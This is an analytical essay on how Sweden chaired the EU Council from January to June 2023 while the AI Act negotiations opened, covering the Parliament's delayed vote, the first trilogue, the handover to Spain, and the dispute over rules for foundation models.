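# Sweden's 2023 EU Council presidency and the AI Act negotiations

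## What a Council presidency does and what Sweden planned for 2023

Sweden held the presidency of the Council of the European Union from 1 January to 30 June 2023, its third after 2001 and 2009. In the Council, the governments of the 27 member states negotiate and adopt EU laws together with the directly elected European Parliament. Member states take turns chairing it for six months each. The European Council, where heads of state and government meet under a permanent president, is a separate body. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. During Sweden's presidency, the Parliament settled its position on the Act and began negotiating the final text with the Council. The Act entered into force in August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

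The country that holds the Council presidency is still a member state with its own interests. Under the rules of the presidency, what Sweden did as chair is separate from what it wanted as a member state.

### How an EU law is made

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Council and the Parliament then work on it separately. In the Council it starts in a working party, where national officials go through the text article by article. For the AI Act this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (Telecom Working Party). The officials take no formal votes. The chair may hold an informal poll, but mostly moves the text forward by circulating one compromise version after another. Whatever the officials cannot settle goes up to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU (their deputies handle telecommunications), and from there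 to the ministers. The *Handbook of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2018), by the Council's permanent staff, the General Secretariat, describes these stages in detail. When ministers vote, the default rule is a qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The position ministers agree in this way is called a general approach. It also serves as a mandate, the text and limits within which the Council's negotiators may make a deal. The Parliament prepares its own mandate in committee, under a rapporteur, the member who leads work on the file.

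Once the Council and the Parliament each have a mandate, they meet the Commission in trilogues. Members of the Parliament attend the political trilogues, which deal with the main disputes. Technical trilogues are mostly for staff, who work through uncontentious points and passages so complex that both sides need to check they understand them the same way. Any deal is provisional until both institutions adopt the text.

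### What the chair controls

The presidency plans meetings and draws up agendas at every level, from working parties to ministers. It decides, in consultation with the Secretariat, when a file is ready for Coreper. Between meetings, the chair can sound out delegations one by one or ask for written comments, which helps it see where each government might yield. If talks stall, the chair drafts a compromise. The presidency also represents the whole Council in trilogues.

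Holding the Council presidency is a large administrative job. Sweden appointed about 280 people to chair some 200 working parties and committees, most of them civil servants from Stockholm or from the Swedish mission in Brussels. Over the six months, they and their ministers ran 37 formal ministerial meetings, 80 meetings of Coreper and 2,225 at working level, and represented the Council at roughly 100 official trilogues and 400 technical ones. These figures, which cover all EU legislation, come from the Swedish Government's report on the presidency to the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, *Redogörelse för det svenska ordförandeskapet i Europeiska unionens råd första halvåret 2023* (2023). The chairs were free to drive negotiations forward within the presidency programme and the limits the government set. Working party chairs had to report results and next steps within two hours after each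 meeting ended.

A presidency cannot write the Council's position by itself. Any letter or statement that expresses a Council position needs the agreement of the Council or Coreper. Before a trilogue, the chair of Coreper sums up the ambassadors' discussion, and that summary becomes the presidency's mandate for its talks with the Parliament. If the Parliament then asks for something outside the mandate, the presidency has to go back to the other governments. Even on procedure, the presidency can only make proposals, which the Council decides on by simple majority.

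The country holding the presidency must also be neutral. According to the Council of the EU, it "cannot favour either its own preferences or those of a particular member state". In the working parties, a separate delegate speaks for that country. The General Secretariat of the Council advises the chair and the delegate to clarify their relations before the meeting, to avoid both "blatant collusion" and open contradiction. It adds that chairs who present their own country's views seriously compromise their authority.

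How well the duty holds in practice is less certain. The political scientist Frank Häge notes that member states have given the chair procedural powers which a holder could use for its own ends, and he treats this as a central problem of the office (*The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, 2019). In its guidance, the Secretariat also allows a presidency to set political priorities in its choice and handling of files, and accepts that drafting a compromise inevitably means making political choices. According to *What is the Presidency of the Council of the EU*, by the think tank IIEA, the chair mainly influences the pace and management of the work. That seems about right for a file like the AI Act. Ministers had agreed their text before Sweden took over, so a Swedish chair had less scope to shape the content than a chair who starts with a fresh proposal, at least until the trilogues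 required someone to draft concessions.

### The AI Act on 1 January 2023

Telecommunications ministers had agreed on that text on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, called it "a delicate balance" between promoting AI and respecting fundamental rights. Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels* that the Czech presidency also admitted the text was "lengthy and complex".

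The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. The uses banned in the Council's version included social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits), by companies as well as public authorities, and AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of particular groups, including people in a weak social or economic situation. Police could use "real-time" biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places only where strictly necessary for certain purposes. High-risk systems are those whose use, for example in hiring, could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies may sell these, but they must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and technical documentation. A third group is subject to transparency rules. Anyone who uses an emotion recognition system, for instance, has to inform the people exposed to it. Most other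 AI, such as a spam filter, carries no new mandatory duties.

Many of the Council's changes to the Commission's proposal made the rules lighter. The press release *Council of EU* (Council of the EU, 2022) lists a narrower definition of AI, an extra filter to keep systems without significant risks out of the high-risk category, and requirements that would be "less burdensome" to meet. Small companies got lower caps on fines. Ministers stated explicitly that the Act would not cover national security, defence and military uses, and they left the detailed rules for general-purpose AI to a later implementing act. They also tightened some provisions by banning social scoring by private companies and requiring certain public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems. Still, Sweden inherited a text that already leaned towards innovation and lower compliance costs, so its presidency should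 not be credited with that tilt just because it matches what Sweden liked.

The governments did not fully agree either. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, backed the general approach but said there was "still room for improvement" and wanted Germany's concerns taken up in the trilogues, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from eco, the German internet industry association. A presidency negotiating on such a text has to pay attention to the governments' positions as well as the Parliament's.

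As of 1 January 2023, the Parliament had not adopted a position. Trilogues could not start until it did, and Sweden could not control when that would happen.

### A new government and a war

Sweden's government was less than eleven weeks old when it took over the presidency. Ulf Kristersson, leader of the centre-right Moderate Party, became prime minister after the September 2022 election, and his government took office on 18 October. It was a right-wing coalition that relied on the Sweden Democrats, a far-right party outside the cabinet, for support in the Riksdag. Jessika Roswall, the minister for EU affairs, coordinated the preparations. Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, was responsible for digital policy.

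Much of the groundwork was done before the government took office. Swedish officials began preparing in 2020, under a Social Democratic prime minister, and started to nominate working party chairs and draft the programme in the autumn of 2021. Sweden also shared an 18-month programme with France and Czechia, which chaired the Council before it. The Council approved that shared programme in December 2021.

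Two months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Swedish Government wrote in its report to the Riksdag that this radically changed the conditions for the presidency, and that keeping the EU united over the war had clearly become the most important task. Sweden would also have to handle many legislative proposals on which negotiations had begun or needed to begin, including the AI Act.

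Kristersson presented the programme in the Riksdag on 14 December 2022 and in the European Parliament on 17 January 2023. The Swedish Government's *Priorities of the Swedish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* lists four priorities: the security and unity of the EU, its competitiveness, the shift to green energy and a greener economy, and the defence of democracy and the rule of law.

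The war comes up in nearly all of these plans. Under security, the government put military and economic support for Ukraine first, together with Ukraine's path towards the EU. Under competitiveness, it conceded that "the most urgent political attention is by necessity devoted to the war" but argued that long-term growth needed attention as well. The section on energy opened with high and volatile prices. The full programme (Swedish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2023) has a chapter for each of the Council's ten formations, and every chapter's introduction mentions Russia's aggression, including those on agriculture and on education and culture. The pages on the four priorities do not mention AI. The closest they come is a reference to "successful digitalisation" as one of the conditions for a sound and open economy.

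### The passage on AI

Three sentences on page 25, under "Telecommunications", cover AI. The government presents the development of new technologies, "especially in the field of artificial intelligence", as a tool for a more innovative, competitive, inclusive, secure and sustainable Europe. It says this includes "introducing uniform rules on artificial intelligence within the internal market". The presidency also undertakes to open negotiations with the Parliament and "advance them as far as possible".

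The Swedish passage argues for regulation on the single-market ground that companies should face the same rules in every member state. This was a normal argument for the Act, and the Council itself had described the proposal as a uniform legal framework. But the Council had also cited safety and fundamental rights, while the Swedish passage mentions neither rights nor risks, apart from the words "inclusive" and "secure". It presents the rules as part of developing the technology.

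Sweden committed only to starting the AI Act talks and taking them as far as it could, with no target date and no promise of a deal. It used the same formula for the digital identity wallet and the Data Act, so the wording is not evidence of special caution about AI. The government did aim to conclude some other negotiations, such as those on a partnership agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Promising to conclude the AI Act would have been rash, since the Parliament had yet to agree its position. *AI, digital identity wallet and data at heart of Swedish EU Council* (Mangin, 2023) lists AI first among the presidency's digital files, as does the programme.

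In this passage, the government states no aim for the content of the Act, such as a longer or shorter list of banned practices or a wider or narrower high-risk category. The presidency's neutrality and the Council's already fixed position partly explain this. But elsewhere in the same programme the government did take positions on substance, arguing that police need access to electronic evidence, including encrypted data, and calling for rules that reduce the regulatory burden on business. The silence on the AI Act is therefore weak evidence about what Sweden wanted from it.

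### What ministers told the Parliament

In January 2023 Swedish ministers presented the programme to the Parliament's committees. Two hearings on 24 January touched on AI. Slottner and Johan Forssell, the trade minister, appeared before the internal market committee, which shared the lead on the AI Act with the civil liberties committee. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Swedish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities* (2023) reports that the presidency hoped to begin negotiations on the AI Act and on rules for political advertising. Members asked about the Act, and biometric mass surveillance also came up. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2023) list twelve members who spoke besides the committee's chair, but not what they asked or how the ministers replied.

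Ebba Busch, the minister for energy, business and industry, presented the digital priorities, including AI, to the industry committee before turning to energy, according to Kottmayer's account of the session for a chemistry association (*ITRE*). The Swedish Government had also scheduled Slottner for this hearing, but Kottmayer names only Busch and the education minister, Mats Persson, as presenters. Slottner probably had a scheduling conflict, because the internal market committee had moved its session to the same afternoon.

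The civil liberties committee questioned the ministers for justice and migration on 30 January. According to Agence Europe's *Swedish Presidency of EU Council promises to remain ambitious on asylum*, members mainly pressed them on their commitment to the European project and on how much room to act the Sweden Democrats left them in migration and home affairs.

The reported statements on the AI Act went no further than the programme. This is roughly what one would expect from the Secretariat's guidance, under which presidencies should keep committees informed but avoid being drawn into negotiations there. The Parliament also did not yet have a negotiating position. On 26 January, two days after the hearings on digital policy, it held another technical meeting on the Act and discussed a new draft of the criteria for high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, European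 Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems*.

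## The opening of the AI Act negotiations, January to July 2023

Sweden spent most of its presidency waiting for the Parliament to agree on its position on the AI Act. The Parliament adopted that position on 14 June, and the first trilogue took place the same day. Sweden's term ended on 30 June.

### How the vote slipped from March to June

At the start of the year the delay looked short. In January, eco's *Highlights from the Past Weeks* put the earliest likely vote in February or March. The law firm Bird & Bird expected one by the end of March, according to its briefing on the Swedish presidency. That would have left Sweden three months to negotiate.

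The Parliament's two rapporteurs for the Act were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. By 22 March they had a new timetable for finishing the Parliament's internal talks in April, after two more technical meetings and three political ones, according to Table.Media's *New roadmap for the AI Act in parliament* (2023). The two lead committees then planned to vote on 26 April, with a plenary vote possible on 31 May, according to Mangin's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*.

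That plan also failed. *AI Act talks in European Parliament will continue into May* (Wallace, 2023) reports that on 19 April members cancelled what should have been the decisive political meeting because the technical work was going slowly. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* instead attributes the delay to new systems, which had led members to rethink their plans and postpone the committee vote.

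The two explanations overlap, since new rules for such systems meant more technical work. But ChatGPT probably explains the last few weeks of delay better than the earlier weeks. The end-of-March date had already passed when members postponed the April vote, and they had many older disputes to settle. For example, the centre-right European People's Party opposed a ban on using AI for general monitoring of people's communications. The other groups dropped the ban, and in exchange the party accepted tighter limits on biometric identification from recorded material, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

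The political groups reached their deal on 27 April. On 11 May the two committees adopted the draft mandate by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The plenary approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*). It also rejected last-minute amendments to restore exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, setting up a clash with the Council.

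### The Council while it waited

The Council already had its mandate, so its officials had no AI Act compromise to negotiate until the Parliament voted. Meanwhile, the Telecom Working Party examined two other proposals, one on cheaper broadband construction and one on making public administrations' digital systems work together across borders. Sweden drafted two compromise texts for the second proposal, with changes that included bringing it into line with the AI Act. These details come from the Council's summary of the telecommunications ministers' meeting on 2 June, which IEU Monitoring (2023) republished.

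The AI Act was not on the agenda of that Luxembourg meeting, although the Parliament's committees had voted on it three weeks earlier and the plenary vote was twelve days away. The draft minutes, the Council of the EU's *Entwurf eines Protokolls* (2023), list progress reports on three other proposals. Sweden also briefed ministers on the negotiations with the Parliament over the Data Act, the digital identity rules and the ePrivacy regulation.

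AI came up in two other items. Sweden reported on a conference on AI and sustainability it had held in Gothenburg on 2 and 3 May. The conference concluded that developers should consider environmental, social and legal consequences. Denmark then opened a short exchange on how governments were handling the use of AI. According to the Council's summary, this exchange was "outside the legislative process in the EU".

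*Verslag formele Telecomraad 2 juni 2023*, the Dutch government's account to its parliament (Adriaansens and Van Huffelen, 2023), says the Danish item was about generative AI, which produces text or images. Ministers described how they supported innovation, small companies and AI skills, and named ethics, transparency and cybersecurity as concerns. Several countries were writing guidance for companies and public bodies. Over lunch, ministers also discussed how to keep digital regulation friendly to innovation.

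The AI Act came up only when Spain presented its plans for the second half of the year. Spain called the Act a historic opportunity for Europe and said it would focus on completing the negotiations. The Netherlands agreed that finishing them was important.

The Act's absence from the Swedish agenda has limited significance. All three laws on which Sweden briefed ministers were already in trilogues, whereas there were no negotiations on the AI Act to report on yet. Sweden could still have scheduled a debate on where governments might give way once the Parliament had voted, but a public debate might have shown the Parliament which concessions the Council would consider. A working party or Coreper was a better place for that discussion.

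### The first trilogue

After the vote on 14 June, Tudorache asked the plenary to send the file to negotiations with the other institutions. According to the verbatim record, he added, "In fact, we start tonight" (European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023)).

The best account of what followed is the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, sent to the other governments on 10 July. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission each outlined its priorities, and they gave technical staff "a broad mandate" to work on the entire proposal. The note records no agreement on any disputed point.

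The Swedish presidency represented the Council, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) confirms, but neither account names the person who spoke for it. Jessika Roswall, the EU affairs minister, was in Strasbourg that day and took part in four plenary debates, including ones on investment and the rule of law in Poland. The Swedish Government's list of its ministers' appearances in the Parliament includes no speech in the previous day's plenary debate on the AI Act. The trilogue was a separate meeting, so these records do not establish who attended it.

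People who followed the file closely treated the meeting as a formality. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), writing for a digital rights organisation in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, call it a "handshake" meeting. The law firm K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) applies the term "first operational trilogue" only to the next meeting, in July. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue* reports that Benifei, who would have had little reason to play down his own negotiations, said on 21 June that the first political negotiations with the Council would take place on 18 July.

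### The handover to Spain

Spain was preparing for its Council presidency while Sweden still held the role. On 26 May it sent the other governments a note that made the AI Act a leading priority for its term and promised its "best effort" in the negotiations, Agence Europe reported. On 29 June it asked governments to clarify their positions on the main disputes, according to Ceraulo and Reis.

The Telecom Working Party then spent all of 5 July on the Act. Spain offered governments several options on each dispute. For instance, they could move towards the Parliament's definition of AI, keep their own or wait for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose definition the Parliament had followed (Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*). Support was growing for leaving the definition until September. Most governments defended the Council's text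 on the classification of high-risk systems.

By 10 July, technical staff had met twice since the first trilogue and worked through less controversial parts of the Act: most of the duties of companies that supply or use high-risk systems, the bodies that check those systems, and the rules on standards, certificates and registration. They provisionally agreed, for example, that a supplier must put its name and contact address on a high-risk system or, if that is impossible, on its packaging or accompanying documents. They marked for later any passage that depended on a bigger dispute, such as exceptions for the police or the rules for foundation models.

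Spain's note gives no dates for these two meetings. They could have taken place in Sweden's last sixteen days, in Spain's first ten, or one under each, so it is unclear which country chaired them. Spain judged that the agreed passages fell within the Council's existing mandate, and planned to ask Coreper to confirm them on 14 July. Whichever country chaired them, the meetings involved no major concession by the governments.

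Spain and the Parliament chose two topics for the political trilogue on 18 July. One was support for innovation, especially regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision before release. The Parliament wanted to require every member state to set one up, while the Council's text left this optional. Spain suggested accepting the requirement but letting countries share a sandbox or join one at EU level. It also asked governments whether they could accept the Parliament's proposal that systems leaving a sandbox be presumed to meet certain requirements. The Council also wanted to let companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, which the Parliament's text did not allow. Spain proposed keeping this option with stronger safeguards.

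The other topic was the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the Parliament's text, anyone using a high-risk system would first have to assess how it could affect people's rights. The Council's text did not require this. Spain was willing to accept the requirement, but only for public-sector users and only for matters that other assessments, such as those under data protection law, did not cover. It also wanted to drop the Parliament's six-week consultation with authorities and representatives of the people affected, or make it voluntary.

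These were the first real trade-offs of the negotiation, and they required a revised mandate from Coreper. Spain admitted that it had no draft wording on either topic because of the "very short time frame". It aimed only to agree on the main principles on 18 July and leave the drafting to technical staff.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, after three days of talks (Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023)). The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The Council adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

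### A kept promise and a formal opening

The Swedish Government's account of the outcome to the Riksdag was modest. It listed the AI Act among the negotiations that Sweden began, separately from digital laws on which Sweden reached agreement with the Parliament. Sweden kept its promise as the programme worded it, "as far as possible". It opened the negotiations on the first day it could and held one meeting.

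Sweden represented the Council in roughly 100 official trilogues, one of which concerned the AI Act, and roughly 400 technical ones, at most two of which did. It settled none of the political disputes and, as far as the July note shows, left Spain no draft compromises on the first two topics. So I would not say that Sweden negotiated the Act in the ordinary sense of the word.

The opening meeting still probably saved a few weeks, because its broad technical mandate let staff start on the text in June instead of waiting for the political trilogue in July.

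A different Council presidency could not have started the negotiations earlier, because only the Parliament could decide when to vote. Even a more eager country probably could not have settled much in the sixteen days left after the vote. Spain had made the Act its top digital priority, but it did not hold a trilogue on specific disputes until 18 July, almost five weeks after the vote. By 19 September there had been no further trilogue, and negotiators were still only closing in on a deal on sandboxes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement*. They approved the requirements for high-risk systems at the third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October (Agence Europe's *AI Act*).

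At the same pace, Sweden would probably not have finished the law even with a vote in March. With a similar gap after the vote, the first substantive trilogue would have come in early May, leaving time for perhaps two or three before the end of June. Spain needed most of its six months, although part of that time was lost to the summer break.

Another chair might have made some progress between the committee vote on 11 May and the plenary vote on 14 June. The Parliament's likely position was public by then, and a chair could have asked governments for their views on sandboxes and impact assessments, as Spain did a few weeks later. Spain might then have gone into the July trilogue with draft wording. But the plenary could still have changed the text, and governments had little reason to offer concessions before the Parliament had formally asked for them. At best, the negotiations would have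 been a few weeks further along when Spain took over.

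## General-purpose AI and foundation models during the Swedish presidency

When technical staff began working through the AI Act in the summer of 2023, they postponed the rules for foundation models. The Act classifies AI by its use, but these models have no single use. The same language model can draft advertisements, summarise court files or rank job applicants. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a technology without a specific purpose is hard to place in any of the Act's risk categories.

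The Commission had written its 2021 proposal mainly with particular applications in mind. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that at most 5 to 15 per cent of them would be high-risk. But a model that other companies build into thousands of products can end up in both high-risk applications and ones that are not. By June 2023 the Council and the Parliament had found quite different ways to deal with this.

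### The Council's text and the Parliament's text

Ministers adopted the Council's text six days after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since a Czech compromise proposal of late September, according to Open Future, so they were not a response to ChatGPT. By January 2023 the chatbot had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

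The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, but not the language models inside them. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to a general-purpose system that could serve a high-risk use or become part of a high-risk product. The Commission would decide how they applied in a later implementing act. When ministers adopted the text, the Council said the Commission would first have to hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment, taking account of technical feasibility and market developments. Until then, companies would know that they were going to have duties but not what those duties would require in practice.

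Postponing the details left governments some influence over them alongside the Commission. Governments have more say over implementing acts than over delegated acts, the other main kind of secondary EU rule, as Spain noted in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023).

The Parliament put its duties directly into the law, in Article 28b, and aimed them at the models. It defined a foundation model as one that a company trains on broad data at scale, designs for generality of output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Under the text that the two lead committees adopted in May, which Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, summarises, the provider of any such model would have to:

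- show through design, testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- examine whether its data sources were suitable and whether they might be biased
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity
- meet sustainability standards
- write extensive technical documentation, and instructions that companies building on the model could understand
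- register the model in an EU database before making it available in the EU

Providers of models for generative AI had extra duties. These included publishing a "sufficiently detailed summary" of how they had used copyrighted training data.

In its November note, Spain told the other governments that the two institutions had focused on different parts of the supply chain but seemed to have the same concerns. This describes their aims fairly, but the two texts would have affected the companies involved differently.

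### A hiring tool under both texts

Suppose one company develops a language model and a second company uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications, which it sells to employers. Hiring is a high-risk use, so under either text the second company would have to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems. The Parliament had added a condition that high-risk systems must pose a significant risk of harm, but a tool that decides which applicants an employer sees first would probably meet it.

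Under the Council's text, the model developer would have to meet some high-risk requirements if its product counted as a general-purpose system that could be used for hiring. Those requirements would apply only in the form the Commission chose in an implementing act. Until that act applied, the hiring tool's maker would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer for information about the training data. If the model had learned to associate engineering with men's names, the toolmaker could discover this by testing the finished tool, but might be unable to trace the cause.

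Under the Parliament's text, the developer's duties would begin before any toolmaker used its model. The developer would have to check the training data for bias, test the model for foreseeable risks and write documentation that the toolmaker could use, even if its only customer used the model to write advertisements. The toolmaker would get better information, but developers would bear costs for models that were never put to a high-risk use.

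### What Sweden did as chair

On 4 May, a week before the committees voted, the Parliament's co-rapporteur Dragoş Tudorache said he expected governments to discuss general-purpose AI in the Council too. In the autumn they had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. "I think the reality has changed since the fall", he said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), and he guessed that quite a few governments agreed.

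The Dutch government was among those that wanted rules for general-purpose AI. In *Raad voor Vervoer, Telecommunicatie en Energie*, a letter of 26 May to the Dutch parliament, Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2023) wrote that the Netherlands would press the Swedish presidency to open negotiations as soon as possible once the European Parliament had a position. They were still studying the European Parliament's proposals for foundation models and expected them to be discussed in the trilogues. They did not ask in the letter for a separate debate among governments first.

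Sweden did not obtain a new mandate on general-purpose AI and foundation models. A late September note from the Council of the EU (2023) describes the Council's mandate as the general approach of December 2022, as amended by the mandate that ambassadors granted on 14 July, when Spain held the presidency.

No Swedish discussion paper or questionnaire on foundation models has been found either. The Telecom Working Party met on 13 June, the day before the first trilogue on the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2023) for that day includes preparations for a trilogue on the Data Act but nothing on the AI Act. The Council of the EU's agenda for 19 June again lists the Data Act, and its only AI item is a report on a convention that the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, was negotiating. The Council of the EU's notice for 5 July, Spain's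 first agenda, does include the AI Act.

Between those two June meetings, Sweden hosted the working party in Stockholm for two days. The Council of the EU lists a single topic, the possibilities and challenges for innovation-driven and technology-driven companies, "with focus on connectivity, AI and data". That topic concerns business conditions rather than the Council's negotiating position, though officials may well have talked about foundation models there.

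Slottner, the digital policy minister, also left out the AI Act when he briefed the Riksdag's EU committee on 26 May. According to Riksdagen's *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden* (2023), he covered broadband, public-sector data systems, cybersecurity and the future of the telecoms industry. The exchange on generative AI that Denmark had requested for the June ministers' meeting came under other business. When asked whether he wanted to highlight anything under that heading, Slottner said no, and no member had a question.

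This suggests that Sweden did not open a formal debate on foundation models in May or June. It could still have taken informal soundings, and presidencies often restrict the circulation of their notes. The lack of a formal debate also does not show what the Swedish government thought of Article 28b, because a chair would have had reason to wait for the plenary vote whether it supported or disliked the Parliament's approach.

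The delay probably had little effect at first. On 19 June Agence Europe reported that early talks were likely to focus on foundation models, but Spain and the Parliament began with sandboxes and impact assessments instead. In late September Spain was still postponing other passages until negotiators had settled on an approach to foundation models. An earlier round of questions from Sweden might have given governments some warning of how far apart they were. It is less clear that this would have brought the governments closer, because they did not yet have a concrete compromise to object to.

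### Gothenburg and Luleå

Outside the legislative process, Sweden held a conference on AI in Gothenburg in early May. Over 140 people from EU bodies, the public sector, business and universities attended, according to Lindholmen Science Park's *EU conference highlighted AI for cities* (2023).

According to Adriaansens and Van Huffelen, Slottner said in his opening remarks that sustainable AI could become a European trademark. Europe would concentrate on ethics, quality and reliability rather than try to beat the United States to the most innovative applications or China to the largest datasets. Lindholmen Science Park reports that he also argued for one EU regulation instead of 27 national ones, saying, "Today, AI is not as regulated as we might need."

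These remarks go further than the presidency programme, which presented uniform rules mainly as part of developing the technology. The responsible minister was willing to defend the AI Act in public as an answer to people's worries about AI, but his remarks do not show whether he wanted duties for foundation models.

Most of the conference dealt with other topics. The city of Gothenburg demonstrated its digital twin, a computer model of the city that it wants to use to plan traffic and simulate extreme weather. Another example was a Stockholm company that manages school buildings and had used AI to save energy. The Dutch ministers noted that the drawbacks for society, such as the energy data centres consume, got less attention.

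Sweden hosted the fourth ministerial meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which the Commission and the US government coordinate policy, in the northern city of Luleå on 30 and 31 May 2023. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, attended. Anthropic, Microsoft and the German developer Aleph Alpha joined researchers and civil society groups on a panel where generative AI was a main topic, according to AI Sweden (2023), whose scientist Daniel Gillblad took part.

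In Luleå the EU and the United States announced they would commit to a voluntary code of conduct for AI. Vestager promised a draft "in the coming weeks", as eco (2023) reported. The code was separate from the voluntary "AI Pact" that Commissioner Thierry Breton had just agreed to develop with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Breton wanted the pact because he did not expect the AI Act to take effect before the end of 2025. In October 2023 the G7 group of large economies published its own voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, which probably superseded the transatlantic one.

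The Luleå code should not count as a Swedish initiative. Sweden provided the venue and, as Council president, had national officials discuss the preparations beforehand, but the Commission spoke for the EU. The code was also voluntary and did not resolve the disagreement between the Council and Parliament over Articles 4b and 28b.

### Whether to regulate the model or its use

The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) argued against specific rules for foundation models in *To regulate or not regulate generative AI*, published in September 2023. The confederation represents companies, so its article is not evidence of the government's position.

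The confederation mainly argued that risk depends on use. The developer in the hiring example cannot know how a toolmaker will rank applicants, so it cannot assess the danger in advance. The confederation also complained that nobody had studied what the proposals would cost or how they would affect competitiveness. It expected the largest American companies to cope with expensive requirements more easily than small European ones. It preferred codes of conduct for the models, and it wanted the Council's text narrowed so that general-purpose systems would face rules only in a concrete and significant high-risk application.

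The case for regulating models starts from their developers knowing more about them than the companies that build products on them. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, argued that developers of general-purpose AI should bear most of the responsibility because they have the resources and knowledge to comply. A company that builds a tool on a model cannot easily correct a bias that comes from training data it has never seen. If the developer corrects it, every product built on the model benefits. Gstrein and colleagues report a similar rationale from Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the Parliament, who described the aim as addressing harms early, whatever the eventual application.

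Some harms do not involve a high-risk product. Gstrein and colleagues mention phishing campaigns, and lawyers in the United States and South Africa who submitted court documents citing cases that a language model had made up. Rules tied to the Act's list of high-risk uses would do little about a criminal writing phishing emails with a general chatbot.

The confederation's first argument seems the weakest. The Parliament asked developers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks, not to predict every product, and developers can easily foresee that a language model will be used in hiring. The complaint about missing evidence is stronger, although it applies more to the Parliament's text than to the Council's, which required an impact assessment before any detailed duties took effect. The argument about cost is the strongest of the three, because Article 28b placed the same basic duties on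 a start-up as on OpenAI.

### The dispute of autumn 2023 and the final rules

Spain proposed sorting the models into tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" ones. Several governments rejected this, and on 9 November officials in the Telecom Working Party opposed any plan to regulate foundation models. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) called this an unexpected and serious setback. According to Mangin's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, France and Germany were among those who wanted the law to address the risks of AI systems instead.

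Later that month France, Germany and Italy (2023) set out their position in a joint paper. They accepted rules for general-purpose systems because they thought the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. For foundation models they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Swedish confederation had asked for something similar two months earlier. The three countries were not equally firm. According to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*, France held out for "regulated self-regulation" while other countries were somewhat more flexible.

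On 28 November Spain sent ambassadors a note on the coming trilogue, proposing a compromise with two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model would have to evaluate and document it, give information to companies building on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that posed a "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

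Two thresholds would help to identify these models. One was training that used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the other was availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Spain also included the instrument the objectors preferred, a code of practice approved by the Commission, which providers could follow to demonstrate compliance. It kept the Council's earlier approach of using an implementing act for some general-purpose systems that customers could use directly in a high-risk setting.

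Ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. Negotiators settled the question in that month's final talks. The law itself would include binding duties for models, as the Parliament wanted, but the Parliament's opponents secured lighter duties for most models and a large role for codes of practice.

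The final law drops the term "foundation model" and refers instead to general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. It keeps the two tiers, but presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure Spain had proposed. In the hiring example, the developer must now give the toolmaker the information it needs to understand the model and meet its own obligations, whichever tier the model is in. The rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025.

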